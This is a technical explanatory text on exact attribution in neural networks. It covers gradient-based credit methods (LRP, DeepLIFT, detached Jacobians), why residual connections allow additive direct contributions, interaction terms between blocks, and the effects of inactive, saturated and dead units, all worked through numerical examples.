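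An analyst who wants to credit only inputs or components has to deal with r, and one option is to train without biases. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) reports that this reduces accuracy only marginally. It also makes gradient times input equal to integrated gradients from a baseline of zero, because the slope is constant along the line from zero to the input. Grabska-Barwińska removed the biases from a ResNet-50 and retrained it, recovering more than 99% of its performance. The credits at many layers had previously summed to negative numbers although the score was 18.3, but after retraining they summed to the new score, 20.2, at every layer. Maps of positive and negative evidence became more accurate, while unsigned importance maps did not improve much. Grabska-Barwińska concluded that an explanation can be useful without an exact sum.

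Another option is to reassign the biases' credit. Suppose a ReLU receives 2 from the inputs and −1 from a bias, so it outputs 1. Gradient times activation credits the inputs with 2 and the bias with −1. *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) instead gives the bias only what it would produce alone, ReLU(−1) = 0, and credits the inputs with the remaining 1. The paper tests this on transformer sentiment classifiers by deleting the 20% of tokens with the most credit and measuring the drop in the predicted label's probability. With this change, the average drop score rose from 48.94 to 57.69 on one dataset and from 81.63 to 87.11 on another. Random credits scored below 6 on both. So the rule that mixes less of the inputs' influence into the biases works better for ranking words, although the original split was already exact.

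Srinivas and Fleuret prefer to report the bias contributions explicitly. They prove that, for piecewise linear functions in general, a set of scores with one per input feature cannot both determine the output when combined with the input and stay the same throughout a region where the network is a single affine function. Both properties seem reasonable, but an affine function of D inputs has D + 1 parameters, so D scores that depend only on the region cannot also encode the constant.

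### Three slopes for a smooth unit

For a ReLU that is on, the slope is 1 and the output divided by the input is also 1. In smooth activation functions the two differ, and attribution methods have to choose. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show that several well-known methods all run ordinary backpropagation and differ only in the number they use in place of the slope at each non-linearity. For a unit that turns z into f(z), three such numbers are:

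- the tangent, f′(z), as in gradient times activation;
- the ratio, f(z)/z;
- the difference quotient, (f(z) − f(z̄))/(z − z̄), where z̄ is the unit's value on a baseline input.

Take a GELU at z = −1, where the output is −0.159, and let the baseline value be 1, where the output is 0.841:

| Choice | Value | Credit to z | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent | −0.083 | +0.083 | −0.242 |
| Ratio | +0.159 | −0.159 | 0 |
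| Difference quotient from 1 | +0.5 | −1 | 0.841 |

In every row the credit and the remainder sum to −0.159. The tangent gives positive credit to whatever component sent −1 to this unit, and a hidden bias of −0.242 makes up the difference. The ratio gives the same component negative credit. Both calculations are correct. The signs differ because the GELU has a shallow dip with its lowest point near z = −0.75, so at z = −1 its output is negative but would rise if z became more negative.

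The ratio f(z)/z is the basis of layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The method passes the output score back layer by layer as relevance. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to its sum z. If a unit has a relevance of 4 and received 3 from one input and −1 from another, the inputs get 4 × 3/2 = 6 and 4 × (−1)/2 = −2. Each step conserves the total. A unit's relevance includes its output f(z) as a factor, so dividing by z introduces the ratio f(z)/z.

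Conservation, like additivity in general, doesn't justify a rule by itself. Splitting the 4 in proportion to absolute sizes, 3 and 1, also conserves it, but gives positive credit to an input that lowered the result. A more practical weakness is that the ratio can be very large near zero. For a sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 at zero, the ratio at z = 0.01 is about 50, while the tangent's slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that relevance propagation failed to produce meaningful credits in networks with sigmoids or softplus units, a smooth version of the ReLU that is also positive at zero. If all the non-linearities are ReLUs and biases count among a unit's inputs, relevance propagation is the same as gradient times input.

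DeepLIFT, which uses the difference quotient, was proposed by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, partly because gradient times input can jump. For a ReLU with input x and a bias of −10, the output and all the credits are 0 just below x = 10. Just above 10, the output is still close to 0, but x gets a credit of about 10 and the bias about −10. With a reference input of 0, DeepLIFT credits x with only the change in the output. It never credits biases, because they are the same for the input and the reference.

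In the running example, with a reference of x₀ = 0 and a reference output of 0, DeepLIFT gives yet another value for block 1's credit. The sum inside block 2's ReLU rises from −1.5 to 0.5 while the ReLU's output rises from 0 to 0.5, so the quotient is 0.25. The slope from x₁ to the output becomes 2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.25) = 1.75, and since block 1 added 1, its credit is 1.75. The input gets another 1.75 for the part that bypassed block 1. The two credits sum to 3.5, which leaves nothing for biases.

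The credits depend on the choice of reference. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) confirms that a feature with a large credit under one reference can be irrelevant under another. Shrikumar and colleagues regard the choice of reference as part of the question being asked. They use a black background for images of handwritten digits, and either typical letter frequencies or an average over shuffled copies for DNA sequences. The method also has trouble with products of two quantities that both depend on the input. Ancona and colleagues show that its credits may then not sum to the change in the output, and that it fails to give meaningful results in gated recurrent networks.

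### Freezing and the detached Jacobian

Transformers multiply input-dependent factors together in their attention heads, in their normalisation layers and often in their feedforward blocks, many of which multiply a linear function of the input by a gate. Freezing treats one factor as a constant at its value for the current input, which makes the product linear in the other factor. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues distinguish this from linearisation, which approximates a curve by its tangent. The two procedures agree for a ReLU, which multiplies its input by 1 or 0. They differ for a GELU, which is z times Φ(z). Freezing Φ(z) gives a slope equal to the ratio of output to input, 0.159 at z = −1, instead of the slope of the tangent.

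Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, applied freezing to entire language models. Every operation in these models has the form A(x)·x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input. In attention, A contains the attention weights; in normalisation, it contains the division by the vector's size; in an activation such as GELU, it contains the factor Φ. The linear layers have no biases. Golden marks each A(x) as "detached" in the software, so that the forward pass runs as usual but the backward pass treats A(x) as a constant. Backpropagation then returns what Golden calls the detached Jacobian. (A Jacobian is the matrix of slopes of every output number with respect to every input number.) It consists of one matrix J⁺ᵢ for each token, and

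y = J⁺₀x₀ + J⁺₁x₁ + … + J⁺ₖxₖ

where xᵢ is the vector for input token i and y is the model's final vector, before it becomes logits. In Llama 3.2 3B each matrix has 3,072 rows and columns.

The sum matches the model's output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with up to 14 billion parameters. In an earlier preprint, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), Golden reported errors of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic. The error shrinks as the arithmetic gets more precise, as expected from rounding. Because A(x)·x is the layer's own formula, and fixing A(x) at its observed value doesn't change the result, the match confirms that the code is right but is not a discovery about the models.

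Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input, by contrast, gives a result far from the output. If a layer multiplies two linear functions of the input, a and b, its slope has one term for each factor, so slope times input is 2ab instead of ab. With normalisation, changing a vector's length leaves the result unchanged, so the slope in the vector's direction is zero, and slope times input is also zero.

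Golden examined the matrices with a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each pair with a strength. The stable rank is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength, so it is 1 when only one pair has non-zero strength. Across 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama continues with "most", the strongest output directions corresponded to tokens such as "most" and "first". The input directions corresponded to "bridge" and "Marin", along with tokens that had no clear relation to the prompt. In Qwen 3 14B, the matrices for early layers gave unintelligible tokens, but recognisable concepts had emerged by layer 25.

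Some of this follows from the construction. The products J⁺ᵢxᵢ must sum to the model's final vector, which corresponds to the predicted token. If the important matrices are each dominated by one output direction, those directions must add up to roughly the same vector, so we should expect to find the predicted token among them. A separate experiment is more informative. Golden took a detached Jacobian from a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the tokens of an unrelated prompt and mixed the result into that layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. The matrix therefore contains something that later layers can use on another input, although the published results are a pilot with one example from each of three models.

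### Exact maps that disagree

For a ReLU network, the affine map is valid throughout a region. A frozen map is valid only at the input that produced it, which is why Golden calls it "pointwise" linear. For the single GELU, for example, raising z from −1 to −0.9 lowers the output by 0.007. The tangent predicts a fall of 0.008, while the frozen map predicts a rise of 0.016. The frozen map gets the direction of the change wrong even though it reproduces the output at z = −1 exactly, without the remainder of −0.242 that the tangent needs. Likewise, as *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks* (2026) notes, the frozen version of attention gives the true slopes only if the attention weights do not depend on the input.

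Golden argues that small changes to the input matter less for language models, because their inputs are always tokens from a fixed vocabulary, never points between them. That is fair for small changes, but replacing one token with another is a large change. The detached Jacobian has to be recomputed for every new sequence and does not predict what the model would have done with a different word.

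A network can also have more than one frozen map for the same input. Llama's feedforward blocks multiply Swish(Wx) by Zx, where W and Z are weight matrices and Swish(a) is a times a sigmoid of a. Golden's preprint freezes the Swish factor, so all the credit passes back through Z. Freezing the sigmoid and Zx instead would send the credit back through W. Both choices reproduce the block's output exactly, but they can credit different earlier components.

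Control engineers know this problem because they write non-linear systems as A(x)·x to use linear methods. *Optimal Regulation of Nonlinear Input-Affine Systems* (2025) states that the factorisation is unique when the system has one variable, but not when it has several, and that the quality of the resulting controller depends on which factorisation the engineer picks. For the product x₁x₂, the row (x₂, 0) gives all the credit to the first variable, while (0, x₁) gives it all to the second. *Optimizing semilinear representations for State-dependent Riccati Equation-based feedback control* (2022) points out that any mixture of exact factorisations is also exact if the weights sum to 1. Weights of 3 and −2 are allowed, so at (1, 1), where the product is 1, the credits could be 3 and −2. The engineers in that study search for the mixture that gives the best controller. Attribution needs a similar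 outside criterion, such as the deletion test of Yang and colleagues, because all the candidates are exact.

Satkiewicz goes further and deliberately uses a map that does not reproduce the network's score. In the backward pass, the method replaces the ones and zeros of the G matrices with values between 0 and 1 that grow with a unit's input. A path through barely active units then contributes less, and a path that one slightly negative unit had blocked now contributes. Satkiewicz argues that the resulting map follows the network's decision boundary better than the true gradient, which changes abruptly from one region to the next. The evidence so far is visual. In three pretrained image classifiers, including a ResNet-50, a few steps along the modified gradient add recognisable features of the target class to a photograph.

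## Why non-linearities have to be bypassed, premise by premise

A frozen map can split the output of any network exactly, but often in several ways that disagree. Direct contributions involve no such choice inside the blocks. The usual explanation is that residual connections carry each component's output past the non-linearities, which would otherwise spoil the sum. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

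1. The credits given to components must add up to the output.
2. A non-linearity does not preserve sums. For example, ReLU(2 − 3) is 0, which is neither 2 − 3 = −1 nor ReLU(2) + ReLU(−3) = 2.
3. A residual connection gives each component a route to the output that meets no non-linearity.
4. Therefore only networks with such routes give each component a contribution of its own.

The best-known statement about the linear route is in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which says that the residual stream "has a deeply linear structure". The paper calls this very unusual, since even residual image networks apply non-linear functions to the stream itself or whenever a block reads from it.

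### Which functions preserve sums

Requiring credits to add up to the output is a choice about what to measure, and it matters only if the goal is to divide the output into shares. Total effects don't add up to the output, but each one correctly gives the change in the output when a component is removed.

It also holds only on a suitable scale. Suppose the output of 3.5 is the gap between the logits of two classes, so that the softmax gives the favoured class a probability of 0.97. Subtracting either the input's direct contribution or block 1's, which are both 2, lowers the probability to 0.82. Subtracting block 2's contribution of −0.5 raises it to 0.98. The three changes add up to a fall of 0.29, which is neither the probability nor any obvious part of it. No residual connection bypasses the softmax, so analysts explain the logits instead.

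The ReLU example is correct, but it doesn't rule out dividing the output of 0 between the 2 and the −3. Freezing the gate at zero gives each of them 0. The Shapley value, which averages a part's effect over all the orders in which the parts could be added, gives them 1 and −1. A third method gives each part what it produces alone, 2 and 0, and assigns the remaining −2 to their combination.

What these splits lack is a credit for each part that depends on that part alone. To see why no such split exists, suppose that a function g had one:

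g(a + b) = φ(a) + ψ(b) for all a and b

Differentiating with respect to a gives g′(a + b) = φ′(a). The right-hand side doesn't depend on b, so g must have the same slope everywhere, which means it is affine. With a ReLU, the credit for a contribution of 2 has to depend on whether something else contributed −3. This part of the argument is sound, but it doesn't support the full conclusion drawn from it.

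### Hewitt's objection

In an undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt accepts that a linear route exists but asks what anyone gains from it. If the outputs of all the sublayers (the attention layers and MLPs) up to some depth are the columns of a matrix H, then the stream at that depth is H times a vector of ones, so it is linear in the sublayer outputs, with every weight equal to 1.

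When researchers steer a model by adding a vector v to the stream at an earlier layer, many columns of H change. Each later block receives an altered stream and passes it through non-linear units and a normalisation, and attention also draws on other positions. The later state is still a sum of columns with weights of 1, but this linearity doesn't let us predict the effect of v from the original H. The new state is not H·1 + v, or even H·1 + f(v) for some simple f.

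In the two-block example, removing block 1 lowers the output by 1.5, not by its direct contribution of 2, because block 2's output also changes.

Hewitt then argues that the sum does not depend on residual connections. In a plain network, the state after any layer is also a weighted sum of all the layer outputs so far, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest. If a transformer is deeply linear because its state is such a sum with every weight equal to 1, then every network is deeply linear.

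The note's formula for an MLP applies a normalisation after the second weight matrix, so the block's output to the stream is not linear even in the activations of its own units. But many transformers, including Llama 3.1, normalise the block's input instead, so the output is linear in those activations.

### What the residual layout adds

The weights of 0 and 1 do give a valid split, but an empty one. The two-block example can be rebuilt as a plain network with two units in each layer:

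u₁ = ReLU(x₀) = 1 and u₂ = ReLU(2x₀ − 1) = 1

v₁ = ReLU(u₁ + u₂) = 2 and v₂ = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1.5) = 0.5

y = 2v₁ − v₂ = 3.5

This plain network gives the same output as the residual one for every x₀ ≥ 0. Its direct contributions are 4 from v₁ and −0.5 from v₂. The first layer gets no credit, like every layer but the last in a plain network. In the residual version, the same 4 is split into 2 from the input and 2 from block 1. The residual connection therefore makes the split informative about earlier components. Because the two networks compute the same function, this extra information is about the network's internal layout.

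The same sum is available to every later block as well as to the final readout. For instance, the 0.5 inside block 2's ReLU is the sum of 1 from the input, 1 from block 1 and a bias of −1.5. Elhage and colleagues use this to define virtual weights, the product of one layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights. Apart from the scale set by normalisation, virtual weights measure how strongly the earlier layer's output feeds into the later layer, however many layers lie between them. In a plain network, a layer receives input only from the layer directly before it.

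None of this answers the point about interventions. The architecture doesn't determine how much later outputs change, so that has to be measured. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems and recorded how much each later layer's output changed, relative to its original size. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later outputs considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although second-half layers mattered about as much for the prediction.

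These figures are the largest changes over all positions and prompts, so they probably overstate the typical change, which makes the low values in the second half more convincing. They suggest that late layers in this model affect the current prediction mostly through the residual connection, and that direct contributions are a better guide to total effects there than in early layers. But a small change in a long vector can still change a particular logit a lot. Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair mostly in later layers, so even there we can't simply treat the direct contribution as the total effect.

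Hewitt grants that additive interventions often work in practice, and suggests that residual connections may help training find functions on which these interventions work. Hewitt advises judging each method by its results rather than by appeal to the architecture. That seems right for claims about what would happen after an intervention, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim that direct contributions add up to the network's actual output.

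### Freezing a plain network

The conclusion that only networks with linear routes give each component a contribution of its own has a simple counterexample. In the plain version of the example, hold the gates of v₁ and v₂ open. The output becomes

y = 2(u₁ + u₂) − (u₁ + u₂ − 1.5) = u₁ + u₂ + 1.5

Each unit in the first layer now gets a credit of 1, and the later bias gets 1.5. These match the credits from gradient times activation after block 1 in the residual version, because the two networks compute the same function near this input. The split is exact even though this network has no residual connection.

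Freezing the gate of v₁ loses nothing, because that gate is open for every positive input. But without u₂, the sum inside v₂ would be 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the gate of v₂ would be closed. The frozen split takes the open gate as given, so it attributes to u₂ only what passes through the gate and leaves out u₂'s role in opening it. A residual network has the same problem if the analyst wants to follow a component's output through later blocks.

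### Why the paths do not add

A signal in a residual network can go through each block or around it, so a network with n blocks has 2^n paths from input to output. When the blocks are non-linear, the output is generally not the sum of separate contributions from these paths.

For linear blocks this is correct. If block 1 adds a times the stream and block 2 adds b times the stream, the input ends up multiplied by

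(1 + b)(1 + a) = 1 + a + b + ab

with one term for each path. Elhage and colleagues expand transformers without MLPs in this way. They fix the attention weights and set layer normalisation aside, which leaves a product of linear steps, and multiplying it out gives one term per end-to-end path.

When blocks are non-linear, the output can't be fully expanded into separate paths, because f₂(x₀ + f₁) is not f₂(x₀) + f₂(f₁). In the running example, x₀ and f₁ are both 1, below block 2's threshold of 1.5, so block 2 would output 0 for either one alone. It actually receives their sum, 2, and outputs −0.25. After the final doubling, the four separate paths contribute 2, 2, 0 and 0, which sum to 4 instead of the actual output of 3.5. The missing −0.5 comes from x₀ and f₁ together, so it can't be assigned to any single path.

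Switching the blocks on and off shows where it comes from:

| Blocks switched on | Output | New term |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 2 |
| Block 1 | 4 | +2 |
| Block 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 3.5 | −0.5 |

Block 1 alone adds 2 and block 2 alone adds nothing, so without any interaction the full network would output 4. It actually outputs 3.5, so the interaction term is 3.5 − 4 = −0.5. The general method, Möbius inversion, computes the term for any set of blocks by taking the output with only those blocks on and subtracting the terms for all the smaller sets inside it. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that these are the only terms that can be added to recover the output for every on/off setting.

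The familiar measures differ in how they assign the interaction terms. A block's direct contribution is the sum of the terms in which it is the latest block, so the whole −0.5 is assigned to block 2. A block's total effect includes every term it takes part in, so the −0.5 is counted in full for both blocks, giving 1.5 and −0.5. The Shapley value divides the interaction equally between them, giving 1.75 and −0.25. Direct contributions are exact because they follow a fixed rule that assigns each interaction entirely to the latest block in it.

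Removing the non-linearities wouldn't remove the interactions between blocks. If the residual stream starts at 1 and two linear blocks each double it, either block alone adds 1, but together they add 3. The output is still the sum of the paths, but one path runs through both blocks, so its contribution can't be assigned to either one alone. A component's credit is independent of the other components only if it is measured along a route that avoids the later blocks, whether or not they are linear.

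### Deletion, reordering and short paths

The path view goes back to *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016). An ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained models and loses little accuracy when one of them is removed. Veit et al. tested whether paths behave like an ensemble's members in a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks that they had trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs.

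In "Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks", deleting any one layer from a 15-layer plain network reduced it to guessing. Deleting a single block from a 54-block residual network made no noticeable difference, except for a modest loss at the blocks where the image shrinks. Deleting more blocks raised the error smoothly, to about 20% after 10 deletions, which leave 2^44 of the 2^54 paths. By 20 deletions, performance had fallen severely. Swapping random pairs of blocks also raised the error smoothly. The paper concludes that the paths do not strongly depend on each other.

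Tests on language models gave similar results. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy, but intervening on the first layer was catastrophic. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deletion.

Tolerance to reordering is poor evidence that layers' contributions simply add, because swapping layers tests only whether their order matters. Two blocks that each double the stream can trade places with no effect on the output, even though their interaction is as large as either block's own term. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared swapping two layers with copying one layer's weights over the other's. In Qwen3-8B, removing the layers chosen by the swap test did several times less damage than removing those chosen by the copying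 test. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests led to equally good choices. How redundant a model's layers appear therefore depends on the intervention, and no single intervention is enough to show that they are independent.

Veit and colleagues also measured which paths carry the gradient during training. They ran the backward pass along single random paths, going through the blocks on the path and around all the others, and measured the gradient that reached the input. It shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. Some path lengths are much more common than others (over 95% of paths go through 19 to 35 blocks), so Veit and colleagues multiplied the gradient at each length by the number of paths of that length. Nearly all of the total came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, or 10 to 34 layers, which make up 0.45% of all paths. A network trained only on random subsets of 23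 blocks at a time, which gives paths of about this shorter length, had an error of 5.96%, against 6.10% for the full network.

This result has a firmer basis than the ensemble view of the output, because the backward pass multiplies slopes, and once the forward pass has fixed these, the gradient is a sum over paths. In the running example, the four paths have slopes of 2, 4, −1 and −2, which sum to 3, the slope found earlier. But these slopes partly cancel, and multiplying the average gradient size by the number of paths ignores cancellation. The figure of 10 to 34 layers therefore describes the path lengths at which large gradients occur, not each length's share of the final gradient.

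### Expansions with a remainder

*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) later tried to turn the path picture into an equation for the output. It replaces the term that does not split, f₂(x₀ + f₁), with a weighted average of two Taylor expansions of f₂, one around x₀ and one around f₁, plus a remainder. Repeating this through the network gives 2^n paths plus a remainder, and the equation is exact only with the remainder included.

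Adding more Taylor terms does not always make the remainder vanish. The running example suggests why, although the theory assumes smooth functions and a ReLU has a kink. Block 2 outputs zero everywhere near both x₀ = 1 and f₁ = 1, so both expansions are zero at every order, and the remainder contains the whole interaction.

Chen and colleagues rebuilt the logits of several GPT models from such expansions. Over 100 sentences, the rebuilt logits had average cosine similarities close to 1 with the real ones, though cosine similarity compares only direction and would miss an error in overall size. They also used their paths to assign particular roles, such as completing the phrase "into account", to four attention heads in the language model OLMo-7B. When they removed these heads, the relevant logit fell every time, but the falls ranged from 0.157 down to 0.0001. They present the expansions as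 a way of rewriting a network for interpretation, and say that the size of the remainder is an empirical question.

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, multiply every block's output by a number λ and expand the final stream in powers of λ:

x + λ Σ Fᵢ(x) + λ² Σ Fⱼ′(x) Fᵢ(x) + …

Here x is the starting stream, Fᵢ is a block, and j is always later than i. The first sum gives each block's output as if it were the only block. The second sum covers pairs of blocks, multiplying the earlier block's output by the later block's slope at x. In a path through both, the later block would instead be applied to that output. They regard the theorem as a proof of the ensemble view. If so, the members of the ensemble beyond the first order are products of derivatives rather than the shallower networks that Veit and colleagues had in mind.

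Order k has at least as many terms as there are ways to choose k blocks, so the higher orders can outweigh the lower ones unless λ is small. For example, a 100-layer network without batch normalisation failed to train on CIFAR-10 at λ = 1. With λ equal to 1 divided by the square root of the depth, it reached 89.02% accuracy, the same as with batch normalisation at λ = 1.

Attribution has to work for ordinary networks, which have λ = 1, where an expansion around λ = 0 can be inaccurate. In the running example, scaling both blocks by λ gives an output of 2 + 2λ when λ is at most 0.5, because block 2 stays off. Above 0.5, block 2 subtracts λ(λ − 0.5), which is 0.5 at λ = 1. The expansion misses this subtraction and predicts 4 instead of 3.5. The theorem also requires smooth blocks, while the networks in the experiments have ReLUs.

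### Measured interactions

Möbius inversion needs no smoothness and leaves no remainder, but it requires running the network at every on/off setting of its blocks. *Do ResNets Route?* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for two networks trained on ImageNet. ResNet-18 has 8 blocks and therefore 256 settings, all run on 10,000 images. ResNet-34 has 16 blocks and 65,536 settings, all run on 1,000 images.

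They first checked whether the outputs of these partial networks could serve as path contributions. Adding up the outputs of all 256 partial networks of ResNet-18 gave a logit vector about 79 times too long. Averaging them partly corrected the scale, but the top class then matched the full network's on only 0.6% of images. The Möbius terms summed to the correct logits to numerical precision, as they must.

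They then squared the terms and summed the squares for each order, meaning the number of blocks in a term. The sum was largest at order 5 in ResNet-18 and at order 10 in ResNet-34. If blocks acted almost independently, nearly all of the total would be at order 1. For the predicted class's logit in ResNet-18, orders 4 to 6 made up 71.6% of the total, and orders 1 to 3 made up 14.2%.

Random outputs would produce a similar peak. Suppose the 256 outputs were unrelated random numbers with equal spread. A term of order k adds and subtracts 2^k of them, so its expected square doubles with each order. Allowing for the number of terms at each order, orders 4 to 6 would hold 71.7% of the total, and the average order would be 5.3, compared with the measured 5.0. For ResNet-34, random outputs would give an average of 10.7, compared with the measured 9.9. The peak alone therefore can't distinguish organised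 cooperation among five blocks from erratic outputs by badly damaged networks, and 219 of the 256 settings switch off at least three of the eight blocks. The result is compatible with the mild deletions of 2016 because those mostly stayed close to the intact network.

A term's size is also an uncertain guide to its importance. The largest 128 of ResNet-18's 255 interaction terms accounted for 99.7% of the squared total, but a reconstruction from only those terms changed the prediction on about one image in eight.

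Yan and colleagues prove that, for smooth blocks, a term of order k shrinks at least as fast as λ^k as λ becomes small. In their scaling experiment, reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 in ResNet-18 lowered the average order from 5.0 to 1.1, so the contributions became nearly additive. But the network's predictions had changed by then. Agreement with the original top class was 94% at λ = 0.95, 73% at 0.8 and 5% at 0.5. Small enough updates would justify ignoring interactions, but the updates in these trained networks are too large.

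Attention heads in language models interact too. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-2 Small on prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Three heads contribute most directly to the answer, but removing them changed the right name's margin over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects, and the excess must come from interactions.

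Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and removal effect as an irrelevant head, so no score based on these alone can distinguish the two in the intact model. They therefore measured how much more each head mattered after they removed the three main heads. The change in a head's effect equals the sum of all the interaction terms that link it to those three. Ranking heads by the growth in the size of their effect placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues' dose experiment showed that real backups need not be fully dormant. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) provides similar evidence without relying on the backup label. It ran all 1,024 on/off settings of ten heads on the same task and found three that had little effect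 alone but sizeable effects in pairs.

### The version that survives

The slope argument supports a precise version of "must be bypassed". If a component's credit may depend only on its own output, and the credits must sum to the result whatever the other components output, then the result must be an affine function of those outputs. Any non-linearity between the outputs and the result must therefore be bypassed or stay on one linear piece, as v₁ does for positive inputs. A residual stream with a linear readout meets both conditions, as would a network with a separate linear readout from every layer. A plain network meets them only if every layer before the last gets zero credit.

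Linear attribution does not always require bypassing non-linearities. Frozen maps, Shapley values and interaction terms all produce exact sums in plain networks, but the credits they assign depend on what other components did. The bypass also covers only one of a component's paths to the output. In the running example, it fixes block 1's credit at 2, but the −0.5 that arises only when both blocks are on goes to block 2 because block 2 comes later.

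## Inactive, saturated and dead units

A residual connection carries a component's output around the later blocks, but any effect through those blocks depends on their units. Many of these units may output zero on a given input, and gradient methods then give no credit to paths through them. This is sometimes correct but can be badly wrong.

### Three conditions and one backward pass

A unit is inactive on an input if its output is zero on that input. It is saturated if it is on a flat part of its activation function, where the slope is near zero but the output may be large. A dead unit is inactive on every input in a dataset. Papers use these terms differently. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) calls a unit inactive only if it outputs zero on the whole training set, and dead if it then remains inactive.

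Take a unit with incoming weights w, a bias b and an outgoing weight v. It computes z = w·x + b and a = ReLU(z), and the network adds va to a later sum s. Backpropagation starts at the output y and works back:

1. The slope of y with respect to a is v times the slope with respect to s.
2. The slope with respect to z is that number times ReLU′(z), which is 0 when z is negative.
3. The slope with respect to an incoming weight wᵢ is the result of step 2 times xᵢ. The slope with respect to xᵢ, along the route through this unit, is the same result times wᵢ.
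4. The slope with respect to v is a times the slope with respect to s.

When z is negative, steps 2 and 3 give zero whatever step 1 gave. A component that reaches the output only through this unit therefore gets no credit from gradient times activation. Training runs the same backward pass with the error in place of y, so this input provides no gradient for the incoming weights or the bias. It provides none for v either, because a is zero.

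A dead unit is inactive on every training example, so the gradient of the error with respect to its weights is zero and cannot reactivate it. The unit may become active again if weight decay shrinks a negative bias, or if training changes the earlier layers and therefore the unit's inputs x.

Being inactive and being saturated have different effects, although a ReLU that is off is both:

| Unit | Output | Slope | Gradient to what feeds it | Gradient to its outgoing weight |
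|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU at z = −0.5 | 0 | 0 | none | none |
| Sigmoid at z = 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | almost none | close to its largest |
| GELU at z = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | half | none |

Linear attribution can give the sigmoid unit full credit for its output of 0.993 while giving almost none to the components that produced that output. Attention weights saturate in a similar way when one of them is close to 1. The GELU unit is inactive but still passes gradient back.

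### What the residual connection changes

Raise block 2's threshold in the running example from 1.5 to 2.5. Block 1 still adds 1, so x₁ = 2. Block 2 now adds −0.5 × ReLU(2 − 2.5) = 0, and y = 2 × 2 = 4. The slope of y at x₁ is

2 + 2 × (−0.5) × 0 = 2

where the first 2 comes through the residual connection and the rest comes through block 2. Without the connection, y would depend on x₁ only through block 2. The slope would be 0, and block 1 would get neither credit nor a training signal from this input.

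Before block 2 was turned off, block 1's credit was 2 by direct contribution, 1.5 by total effect and 1 by gradient times activation. All three methods now give 2.

They agree only because block 2 stays off in each calculation. Suppose block 1 outputs 4 instead of 1. The gradient predicts that y will rise by 2 × 3, from 4 to 10. But x₁ is now 5, so block 2 switches on and adds −0.5 × 2.5 = −1.25, which makes y 2 × (5 − 1.25) = 7.5. The residual connection kept the gradient nonzero, but the gradient at x₁ = 2 doesn't reflect what block 2 would do above its threshold.

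Some of that information is available from the backward pass, which gives a slope of −1 for the output of block 2's unit, and from the forward pass, which gives the unit's z as −0.5. The unit would therefore lower y if it switched on, but x₁ would have to rise by 0.5 first. A method that reports only gradient times activation discards this information because it multiplies the −1 by an output of zero.

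Some residual networks, including the original ResNet, apply a ReLU after the addition. When the sum is negative, the ReLU's slope is zero, so no gradient passes back through either the residual connection or the block. Attribution in these networks therefore depends on how often the sum is negative.

### When zero credit is right

An inactive unit adds nothing on the given input, so zero is the correct attribution for that input. Its total effect is also zero, because removing it and recomputing the rest of the network gives exactly the same output.

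For the question "why is the output 1 instead of 0?", it can be wrong. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

which is 0 at x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the unit is off and the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives x no credit. Yet the output is 1 instead of 0 only because x rose and switched off a unit that had been subtracting 1. The gradient is correct that small changes to x do nothing. It misses the effect of moving x all the way from 0 to 2.

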